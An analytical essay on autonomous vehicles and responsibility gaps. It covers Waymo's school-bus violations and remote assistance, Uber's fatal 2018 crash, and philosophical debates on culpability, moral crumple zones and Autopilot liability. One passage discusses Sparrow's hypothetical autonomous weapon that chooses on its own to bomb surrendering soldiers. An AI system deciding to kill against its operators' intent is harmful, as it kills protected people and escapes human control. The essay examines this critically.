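At about 7:55 in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, an empty Waymo approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. It sent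 an employee in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved, and there was no crash.

The employee in Michigan was giving remote assistance, so the car was still driving itself. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance, which requires a fast, reliable connection. A remote assistant can take longer to respond because the car waits for an answer. Eleven days after the school bus incident, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an assistant in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to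 the curb, but the car drove itself there. The difference between remote assistance and remote driving matters for safety research, but Teoh and colleagues found that the federal crash database does not separate the two.

A Waymo normally drives with the human out of the loop, but at the school bus the human assistant was effectively in the loop, because the car waited for an answer before passing. The car had correctly stopped, then drove past the bus after the assistant mistakenly answered "no". The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the error. The assistant may have been careless, or the image may have been unclear. The design could also be at fault, since one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus. Waymo might reduce the risk by requiring a second opinion before a car passes a bus it has stopped for.

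This case does not show that remote assistance does more harm than good. Waymo says the assistance is part of why it has been able to expand safely. To judge this claim, outsiders would need to know how often assistants correct the car and how often they mislead it. The same two rates determine whether any reviewer helps.

In earlier violations, the software itself was at fault. Waymo told the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, that its cars sometimes stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on while the bus still had its lights on or its stop arm out (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025. A week later, an NHTSA official wrote to the company about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were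 being picked up and dropped off, but the company refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

The violations continued after the update. By early January, bus cameras had recorded at least 22, with children visible in seven, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the update had worked on 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, but that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

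Waymo says that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, disagrees in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, citing a rough estimate that Waymo's record on school bus violations is perhaps ten times worse. The school district used to record more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers, compared with about two dozen by Waymo in the first half of the school year. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, and neither side has published how often each group encounters a stopped bus. A very good crash record therefore does not settle whether Waymo's cars are safe around school buses.

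### Failures that a crash rate leaves out

The school bus violations do not appear in the crash figures because the cars did not hit anyone. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses have cameras. The same behaviour might have gone unnoticed in a city without bus cameras.

Crash rates also don't measure the effect of many cars failing at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymos stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service. It explained afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation. The power cut produced so many requests that some cars had to wait for an answer. Asking for confirmation was meant to be a precaution, but it made the failure worse because the number of assistants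 did not grow with the number of requests.

Human drivers also make mistakes at dead traffic lights, but they do not all depend on the same software and call centre. If 500 cars each block a road for ten minutes on different days, other drivers can go around them, but if all 500 do so in the same ten minutes, an ambulance may have no way through. The average delay per car would not show this difference, because it is the same in both cases.

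Even a few driverless cars can obstruct emergency crews, as Waymos did in Austin in March 2026. A patient who dies because an ambulance arrives late does not count as a traffic death. Moon (2026), in *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders*, reports that California will penalise companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. Someone who has stopped breathing can die in less time than that, so crews still need a quick way to move the car.

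Waymo's published comparison also leaves out some crashes that its cars may help to cause, because it includes only those in which something touches the Waymo. In October 2025 a Waymo that was not equipped for freeways took a wrong turn onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver trying to go around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The two passengers complained of back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the comparison excludes the crash. The company has a fair reason for this rule, since police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that nobody hit. But Understanding AI found that Waymo's worst mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place, and the rule is most likely to miss mistakes of that kind.

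### Is a lower average enough?

Supporters of driverless cars argue that these failures are real but small compared with the injuries the cars prevent. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road safety officials, says in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites RAND Corporation modelling which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If the crash figures are right, delaying deployment also harms people, though no one can identify who they are.

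One objection to driverless cars is that the people who benefit may not be the people who face the new risks. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 1,000 people a year, including 10 children at school buses. Driverless cars might injure only 200 people a year, but 20 of them might be children at school buses. A parent could reasonably ask why their child should face twice the risk so that other people can be safer.

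Part of the answer is that the same children also walk, cycle and ride in cars. If human drivers would injure another 50 of them elsewhere and driverless cars only ten, the total injured falls from 60 to 30. People who never ride in a robotaxi may benefit in the same way. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, who never agreed to share the road with either driverless cars or drunk drivers. The early evidence on cyclists was unclear because IIHS counted only three Waymo crashes involving them, but by June 2026 Waymo had had nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with about 65 expected from human drivers.

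This answer fails if a group's total risk rises, and an average for all road users cannot rule that out. It also doesn't excuse a danger that the company could remove while keeping most of the benefit. In Austin, Waymo could have paused its service around school hours until it fixed its school bus fault, as the district asked, and still operated at other times.

A pause would also have carried a safety risk. By Waymo's figures, every million miles in Austin driven by average human drivers instead of its cars would add about 2.7 injury crashes. But Koopman suggests less drastic options, such as using the buses' online tracking data to keep the cars away from them, or putting safety drivers in the cars. Waymo's low crash rate strongly supports letting its cars operate without a driver, but does little to justify continuing to send them past school buses while it works on a fix.

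## Whether autonomous machines leave no one responsible

In Austin, a software fault caused Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses. If a car had hit a child, regulators would have questioned the company, and a court might have ordered it to pay damages. It is harder to say who would have deserved the blame, since nobody was driving and no engineer had decided that the car should pass the bus.

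Some philosophers think that machines that learn will cause more and more harm for which no one is morally responsible, although someone should be. They call this a responsibility gap. It differs from an accountability gap, in which there is no way to make any person or organisation answer for a harm. For example, a company may have to answer for a crash that was nobody's fault, while a person who is to blame for a crash may never have to answer for it.

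### Having to answer

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. After the school bus violations, Waymo was the actor and the regulator NHTSA was a forum.

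Bovens includes consequences in the definition of accountability because an actor who risks nothing is only providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they need not come from the body questioning the actor. An ombudsman usually cannot force an agency to change, but can report it to a parliament that puts pressure on the minister. Publishing crash figures, as Waymo does, makes a company more transparent, but it makes the company accountable only if someone can question the figures and act on the answers.

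An actor can be held accountable without being blamed, because the forum may conclude that the actor did nothing wrong. Compensation alone does not make anyone accountable, since an insurer can pay an injured pedestrian without anyone explaining why the car failed to stop.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that people use "responsibility gap" for at least four different problems.

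| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | A driverless car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A contractor cannot or will not say why its software made mistakes about welfare benefits |
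| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to carry it out | A manager sincerely believes that limiting a product's harm to its users is someone else's job |

Even a simple program that does not learn can leave some of these gaps. If a contractor keeps a simple set of rules for deciding benefits secret, citizens who lose their benefits cannot find out why. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that automation moves decisions from officials whom citizens can meet to programmers and data analysts whom they cannot.

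The four problems also need different remedies. Software that explains its outputs may help the doctor talk to the patient, but it will not make anyone culpable for a crash. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to address all four together by aiming for meaningful human control. This requires people to know enough about a system and have enough influence over it for its actions to be properly theirs. The best-known philosophical argument is only about culpability.

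### Machines that learn after they leave the factory

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. A manual describes how the machine will behave, and an operator who uses it as instructed accepts responsibility for the results. For example, a candle's owner is responsible if it burns down their house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

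Matthias argues that no one can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning. His example is a set of lifts in an office tower that learns by trial and error where people will be waiting. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the system might learn to leave idle lifts there, and it would have to unlearn this when the conference ends. It can only find better settings by trying some that turn out to be worse. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer did not program the delay and could not have predicted it.

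The manufacturer can't find a mistake simply by looking inside the machine. In older "expert systems", programmers could read each rule and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large number of connection strengths, which mean little to a human reader, so testers have to infer what it has learned from how it behaves.

Together with a later paper on weapons by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, this gives the following argument:

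1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Some learning machines do harm that no human controlled or could have foreseen.
3. The machine cannot be morally responsible.
4. Therefore, no one is morally responsible for that harm.
5. Someone ought to be.

Matthias thought giving up such machines was unrealistic, so society would have to deal with the gap some other way. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Robillard (2017) observes in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that this is an objection in principle. It would apply even if the weapons never spread and no government ever abused them.

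### The surrendering soldiers

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) imagines an aircraft that is an autonomous weapon system, meaning that it selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. The aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for a threat. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that killing them would frighten others. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

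Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, the army took on the risk. If the weapon has learned from experience, its choices may depend more on that experience than on its original program. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

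The officer who sent the weapon seems a better candidate for responsibility. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts that the same is true for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he thinks a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different. Its orders influence what it does but don't determine it, so the officer would take the blame for the weapon's decision.

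The last candidate for responsibility is the weapon itself. Sparrow links responsibility to punishment, and says that something can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy or remorse. An army could dismantle a weapon that cannot suffer, but that would not punish it. If engineers built a machine that could suffer this way, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to fight instead of people.

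Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to act against an officer's wishes but too immature to be fully responsible. An army could decide to hold the officer responsible. Sparrow thinks this would be unfair to the officer, but that holding no one responsible would be unfair to the people killed.

### People who knowingly take the risk

An officer may not control which target a weapon attacks, but can usually decide whether to send it. If the officer knows that the weapon sometimes attacks people who are surrendering, and sends it where people are likely to surrender, its independence is a poor excuse. It is also a poor excuse for a company that sold the weapon without proper tests and a ministry that bought it anyway. Several people may then be responsible for the deaths. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, suggests that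 existing legal doctrines for people who direct the actions of others could cover robots.

Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He granted that a manufacturer might know that 97% of its lifts work almost perfectly, but argued that this statistic does not rule out errors and so does not help to decide who is responsible. Yet it does seem to help. The makers of the eye-screening software knew from their trial roughly how many patients it would miss, though not which ones. People who put others at risk often know only the odds, and we still blame drunk drivers, who could not have said whom they would hit.

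A person who knows the odds is responsible for taking the risk, but taking it may be a much less serious wrong than the one the victims suffered. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks surrendering soldiers in one of every 10,000 missions. An officer sends it once, to stop a massacre, and it bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The officer may have made a reasonable decision and is not guilty of murder, as a pilot who bombed the same soldiers on purpose would be. Replacing the pilot with a machine removes the person who would have been guilty of the killing, and the officer's responsibility for accepting a small risk does not fully replace that guilt.

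This is the hardest part of Sparrow's argument to answer, but it depends on treating the machine's act as a decision to kill. If the bombing was more like a shell landing in the wrong place, it was not a murder, and there is no murderer to identify. Sparrow makes it a decision by stipulating that the weapon has full knowledge and reasons of its own. He also says that the weapons of his time were still comparable to artillery.

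The government that buys autonomous weapons can foresee more than the officer who uses one. If each mission carries a one in 10,000 risk of an atrocity, each officer can honestly say that an atrocity was very unlikely. The government cannot, because the chance of at least one over 10,000 missions is about 63%. The responsibility gap looks larger if one considers only the person closest to the harm.

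Carelessness is also easier to find than Matthias's examples suggest. In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne (2025) quotes the philosopher Peter Königs as saying that anyone whose "negligent, reckless or malicious behavior" led a machine to cause harm is clearly blameworthy, however autonomous the machine. Königs thinks a responsibility gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. Champagne disagrees, arguing that the maker of a truly autonomous robot has no say in its decisions and therefore no causal link to them.

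Champagne's reply is too broad, because people can share the blame for what another autonomous agent does. A prison that carelessly releases a man who has threatened to kill his wife is partly to blame if he kills her. Champagne also says that nobody has yet built a robot that makes its own decisions in this strong sense. In current systems, people choose the training data and the tests, and decide where the machine will operate. Developers can often stop a machine from learning any further before they release it, so that the version in use is the one they tested, although it may still meet situations that nobody tested.

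Some harm happens even when everyone takes reasonable care. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare it to the collapse of a bridge whose engineers took every reasonable precaution. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain, Simpson and Müller would accept such cases if the technology reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person and fails as rarely as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but part of the dispute about AI is what reasonable care should mean.

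This objection is strongest for new machines with many possible uses. People have started to set standards for machines with narrower uses. The eye-screening trial had accuracy targets, and a clinic that used software known to miss those targets could hardly claim to have taken reasonable care. The more precisely a standard describes what developers and users must do, the harder it is for them to blame the machine's unpredictability.

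Believing too readily that no one is responsible can also be dangerous. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use machines as a pretext for giving up their responsibility for judgement. An officer who expects to escape blame has less reason to ask how the weapon might fail.

### Blaming the machine

Kneer and Christen (2023) presented a case based on Sparrow's to participants in the United States, Japan and Germany. The participants were considerably willing to hold the autonomous system morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who had worked with it. These results suggest that a company or an army could escape some criticism by describing its product as an independent agent. They don't show that a machine can deserve blame, since people also get angry at ordinary objects such as printers.

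*Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) argues that we should take a detached attitude to AI, similar to the one we take to toddlers, and that AI therefore does not undermine our ordinary ways of holding people responsible. "Reactive attitudes" is the philosopher P. F. Strawson's term for responses such as resentment and gratitude, which we direct at people we regard as responsible. We suspend them when someone has an excuse or is not the kind of being that can be responsible. For example, we may stop a toddler from hitting another child without resenting the toddler as we would an adult.

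In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard goes further and argues that holding others responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. He is partly right, since people adapted their ideas of responsibility to factories, railways and limited companies, none of which fitted the model of one person harming another. But the practice may not have adapted to autonomous machines yet, and someone still has to decide what counts as an excuse. If every developer can say "the system learned it by itself", people may apply the ordinary rules about excuses correctly and still find no one to blame.

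### Blaming the firm or the army

Organisations often know and control more than any one member does. An army can test a weapon, collect reports of its mistakes from every unit and withdraw it, while an officer in the field may know only about one mission. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to share responsibility for what such weapons do. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) also holds that collective responsibility can help, but would still prohibit weapons that operate with the human out of the loop.

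An organisation can be accountable, because it can answer questions, pay a fine and change its rules. It is less clear that it can deserve blame, because it does not feel guilt. If Sparrow is right that only a being that can suffer can be responsible, a company cannot be responsible any more than a weapon can. Anyone who thinks that companies can be responsible has to reject that claim.

A company still differs from a weapon in that its directors can understand why it is wrong to kill people who are surrendering, and can change what the company does for that reason. The weapon in Sparrow's example has no such understanding. This supports blaming the organisation, but it may also mean that the blame belongs to the directors instead. If they did everything anyone could reasonably expect of them, it isn't clear what the organisation is guilty of.

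### The problem of many hands

Even when a failure involves several human mistakes, it may be hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about public officials. Bovens describes how organisations end up with traditions and decisions that have no clear author, because many people handle a policy and often leave before it becomes clear that their ideas did not work.

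Many people contributed to Knight Capital's trading loss, although the software that caused it did not learn. The technician, the programmers, the managers and the staff who overlooked the warning emails could each fairly say that their own mistake would have done much less damage without the others' mistakes.

Bovens lists four ways a forum can assign responsibility for what an organisation did. It can hold the whole organisation to account, as the SEC did when it penalised Knight. It can blame the person at the top, who then deals with subordinates internally. It can hold every member answerable for the organisation's conduct. Or it can judge each person by what they actually contributed. Bovens considers this last approach the fairest, but it requires the most evidence. Penalising the organisation avoids having to work out who did what, but it lets a careless manager stay anonymous.

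Sometimes no individual has made a serious mistake. Suppose four teams working on a driverless car each make a defensible compromise that doubles the chance of a certain kind of crash. If the effects multiply, the crash becomes 16 times as likely. An organisation can prevent this by making someone responsible for the combined risk. If it doesn't, its leaders can be held accountable for that failure.

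Learning machines make the problem worse. They involve more people, because the carmaker may use software from one company, a trained model from another and driving data from thousands of customers. They can also make the contributions harder to separate. Investigators could find the old function on Knight's server, but a neural network may contain no identifiable piece of code that a particular person got wrong. If the machine keeps learning in use, its customers also shape its behaviour without intending to, as do its surroundings.

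But a machine can also leave better evidence than a person would. When a Waymo passed a school bus in January 2026, investigators could report the question the car had sent its remote assistant and the answer it received. A human driver might have forgotten what happened or lied about it. Whether automation makes responsibility harder to trace therefore depends partly on what the designers decide to record and who can see the records. *Responsibility gaps and technology* goes further and argues that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility, rather than in any advanced technology. This is largely right for the problem of many hands, since organisations have obscured responsibility without computers.

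### Does someone have to be responsible?

Matthias himself gives an example in which it seems harmless that no one is responsible. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars with a signal delay of 20 minutes and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, so society accepts the loss. Earthquakes and undetectable illnesses also cause harm for which no one is responsible. To show that a responsibility gap is a problem, one has to explain why a death caused by a machine differs from these cases.

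Sparrow wants someone to take responsibility for killings in war out of respect for the people killed. In his view, an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin, and their relatives should be able to learn who was responsible and why it happened. He accepts that some deaths are accidents for which no one is guilty, but objects to a weapon that *typically* makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible. His demand for responsibility is reasonable, though part of it concerns explanation rather than guilt. An army that investigates an attack, explains it to the families and accepts the consequences has shown them some respect, even if no individual deserves punishment.

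*Artificiële intelligentie en normatieve ethiek* (2019), a Dutch article about Sparrow's paper, finds good reasons to ban killer robots but disputes his argument that the responsibility gap is one of them.

Another worry is that developers who can always escape blame have less reason to prevent harm. Königs replies that careless developers remain blameworthy, so they still have a reason to be careful. Champagne objects that a harmless responsibility gap is a contradiction, but this is mostly a dispute about words. If "gap" means that someone *should* be responsible, then a gap is bad by definition. Königs can make his point without the word by saying that no one is to blame for some harms and that this is sometimes acceptable.

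The incentives also depend less on blame than Champagne suggests. A company that has to pay for every injury, even when it is not at fault, has a financial reason to prevent injuries, though whether the law makes it pay is a separate question.

In 2016, the Irish legal scholar John Danaher identified a further problem, which he called a "retribution gap". People who suffer serious harm often want someone to receive a deserved punishment. When a robot causes the harm and no human deserves to be punished, that desire has no proper target. Even a large payment does not close the gap, because what people want still conflicts with what would be just. In Kneer and Christen's experiment, participants' desire for retribution likewise conflicted with the idea that nobody was responsible. One danger is that people will find a scapegoat, perhaps an operator who barely controlled the machine. Madeleine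 Elish would call that operator a "moral crumple zone".

It is not obvious that society should satisfy this desire to punish someone. People who think punishment is justified only by its good effects may see the retribution gap as a reason to explain machine accidents better, not to find more people to punish. But the public may trust courts less if they repeatedly tell grieving families that no one did anything wrong.

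In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This partly answers Sparrow's complaint that blaming the officer is unfair, because the person has agreed to take the blame. It would also give that person a strong reason to refuse to deploy an unsafe weapon, provided that refusing does not end their career.

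The volunteer can take on a duty to answer and perhaps to accept a penalty. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty, just as paying for a window his child broke does not make a father the one who broke it. The proposal closes an accountability gap, but the family of a murdered soldier would still have no one who is guilty of the murder.

Danaher later argued, in a 2022 paper on tragic choices, that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed and two patients who will die without it. Whichever patient the doctor chooses, the doctor fails to meet the other's strong claim to the bed and may feel guilty for years. People sometimes cope by pretending the choice was easy or by passing the burden to someone else. Letting a machine choose means that no person has to bear it.

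The argument works best when both options are bad, a decision is unavoidable and no answer is clearly right. It does not apply to Sparrow's surrendering soldiers, whom the weapon should obviously have spared. Even in the hospital, the machine removes less responsibility than it seems to, because people decided whether it should favour the younger patient or the one who arrived first, and how many beds to fund. The doctor may deserve relief from the individual choice, but the people who set the rules should still have to defend them.

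### No one responsible, or no one within reach

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) treats the concept of a responsibility gap as defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, the "epistemic" gap, which concerns knowledge, and "control misalignment". Keeping problems of knowledge separate is useful because in many supposed gaps someone was responsible, but the victim cannot find out who, prove it, or do anything about it.

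Investigators may fail to identify the person responsible because the records do not show who approved a change to the software. Designers can prevent this by logging approvals and making named people responsible for particular risks. In other cases, the victim knows who is to blame but cannot prove it because the evidence is in a company's confidential files. Better logs help in these cases only if a court or regulator can obtain them.

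Sometimes the evidence clearly shows who is responsible, but that party is hard to hold accountable. A developer may be bankrupt or living abroad. Bovens notes that most European countries also exempt at least some public bodies from criminal prosecution. Mandatory insurance could help the victims of a bankrupt company, but removing a public body's immunity would require a change in the law.

Most failures that people cite as evidence of a responsibility gap are probably of these kinds. Boeing chose to let the 737 MAX's software rely on a single sensor, and the US Army knew from its own tests that the Patriot misclassified aircraft. It may be difficult to divide the blame among the people involved, but their decisions were within human control and foresight.

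A true responsibility gap exists only if the developers tested the machine properly, the users had good reason to deploy it, and no one could reasonably have prevented the harm. An investigator can reach that conclusion only after examining the tests, the warnings and the decision to deploy. A company that refuses to hand over this evidence has not shown that no one was responsible.

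## Blame that falls on the nearest human

After an accident, people often blame whoever was closest to the machine instead of those who had the most control over it. Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects a system's reputation by taking the blame when it fails, even though they barely controlled it.

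The person nearest to an automated system may take blame that belongs at least partly to others, which is the reverse of a responsibility gap. Keeping a human in a nominal role can cause this. If an empty driverless car kills a pedestrian, people question the company that runs it. If the company puts an employee in the driver's seat, the employee may have to answer for the crash, even if the software is the same.

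### Reactor operators and airline pilots

In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators had no direct reading of the reactor's water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Newspapers at first blamed human error, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

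Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. He should have lowered it, but whenever he did, the stall warning came back on. It had stopped because the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading. Airbus had begun replacing that type of sensor, but not yet on this aircraft.

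Elish argues that the rules for certifying autopilots encourage people to blame the pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilots a specified amount of time to take over. If the plane then crashes, the crew is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that the story became public only after investigators had spent months on it. Her few cases illustrate the pattern but do not show how common it is. They do suggest that operators are most at risk of unfair blame in the first days after an accident.

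### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's data and video.

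| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle that will stay out of the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path, and holds back emergency braking for one second | About to look up |
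| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

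The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber set these to turn off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not handle conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system on, assuming perfect sensors. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash.

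Uber had also limited its software's braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After detecting an emergency, the software waited one second without alerting the operator. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a crash, the software did not brake hard to lessen the impact.

Streaming records show that a television show was playing on Vasquez's account throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the spot where, according to the NTSB, she had put her phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no input from her at the time. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said instead that she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played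 on her own phone on the passenger seat.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also found that Uber contributed through weak risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it blamed on the company's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Arizona's light oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

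Uber had originally put two people in each test car. It cut this to one about five months before the crash, which allowed it to run more cars. Its cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones and fired nine of them.

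### Who answered for it

The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons in her letter, which she sent eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety failures. She returned the case to the local prosecutors so they could consider charges against Vasquez.

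Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 (BusinessLIVE, 2023). Her lawyers argued that Uber had knowingly put the public and its backup drivers at risk to keep up with competitors (Phoenix New Times). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

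Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state, and Fortune (2019) reports that the company settled with Herzberg's family. But a settlement does not require a public ruling on fault, so this one left open how much Uber was to blame.

### A jury divides the fault

In another case, a jury did assign Tesla a specific percentage of the blame. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

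Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the company 33% responsible, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. Tesla has to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed.

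Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court in July to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. They argued that very large awards discourage useful innovation, according to iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). A manufacturers' group objected that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026).

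The plaintiffs reply that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending on 9 November, when Tesla again blamed McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

McGee and Vasquez both looked away from the road. The civil jury in McGee's case could give each party a percentage of the fault, but the criminal court had to decide only whether Vasquez had committed an offence. Her conviction therefore does not mean that the judge thought Uber blameless.

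McGee was a Tesla customer who may have believed exaggerated claims about Autopilot. Vasquez was a trained Uber employee who knew she was supervising software under test, so she has less of an excuse. But Uber had more control over Vasquez than Tesla had over McGee, because it chose her shifts, decided whether she worked alone and could watch her on camera.

### Three ways to involve a human

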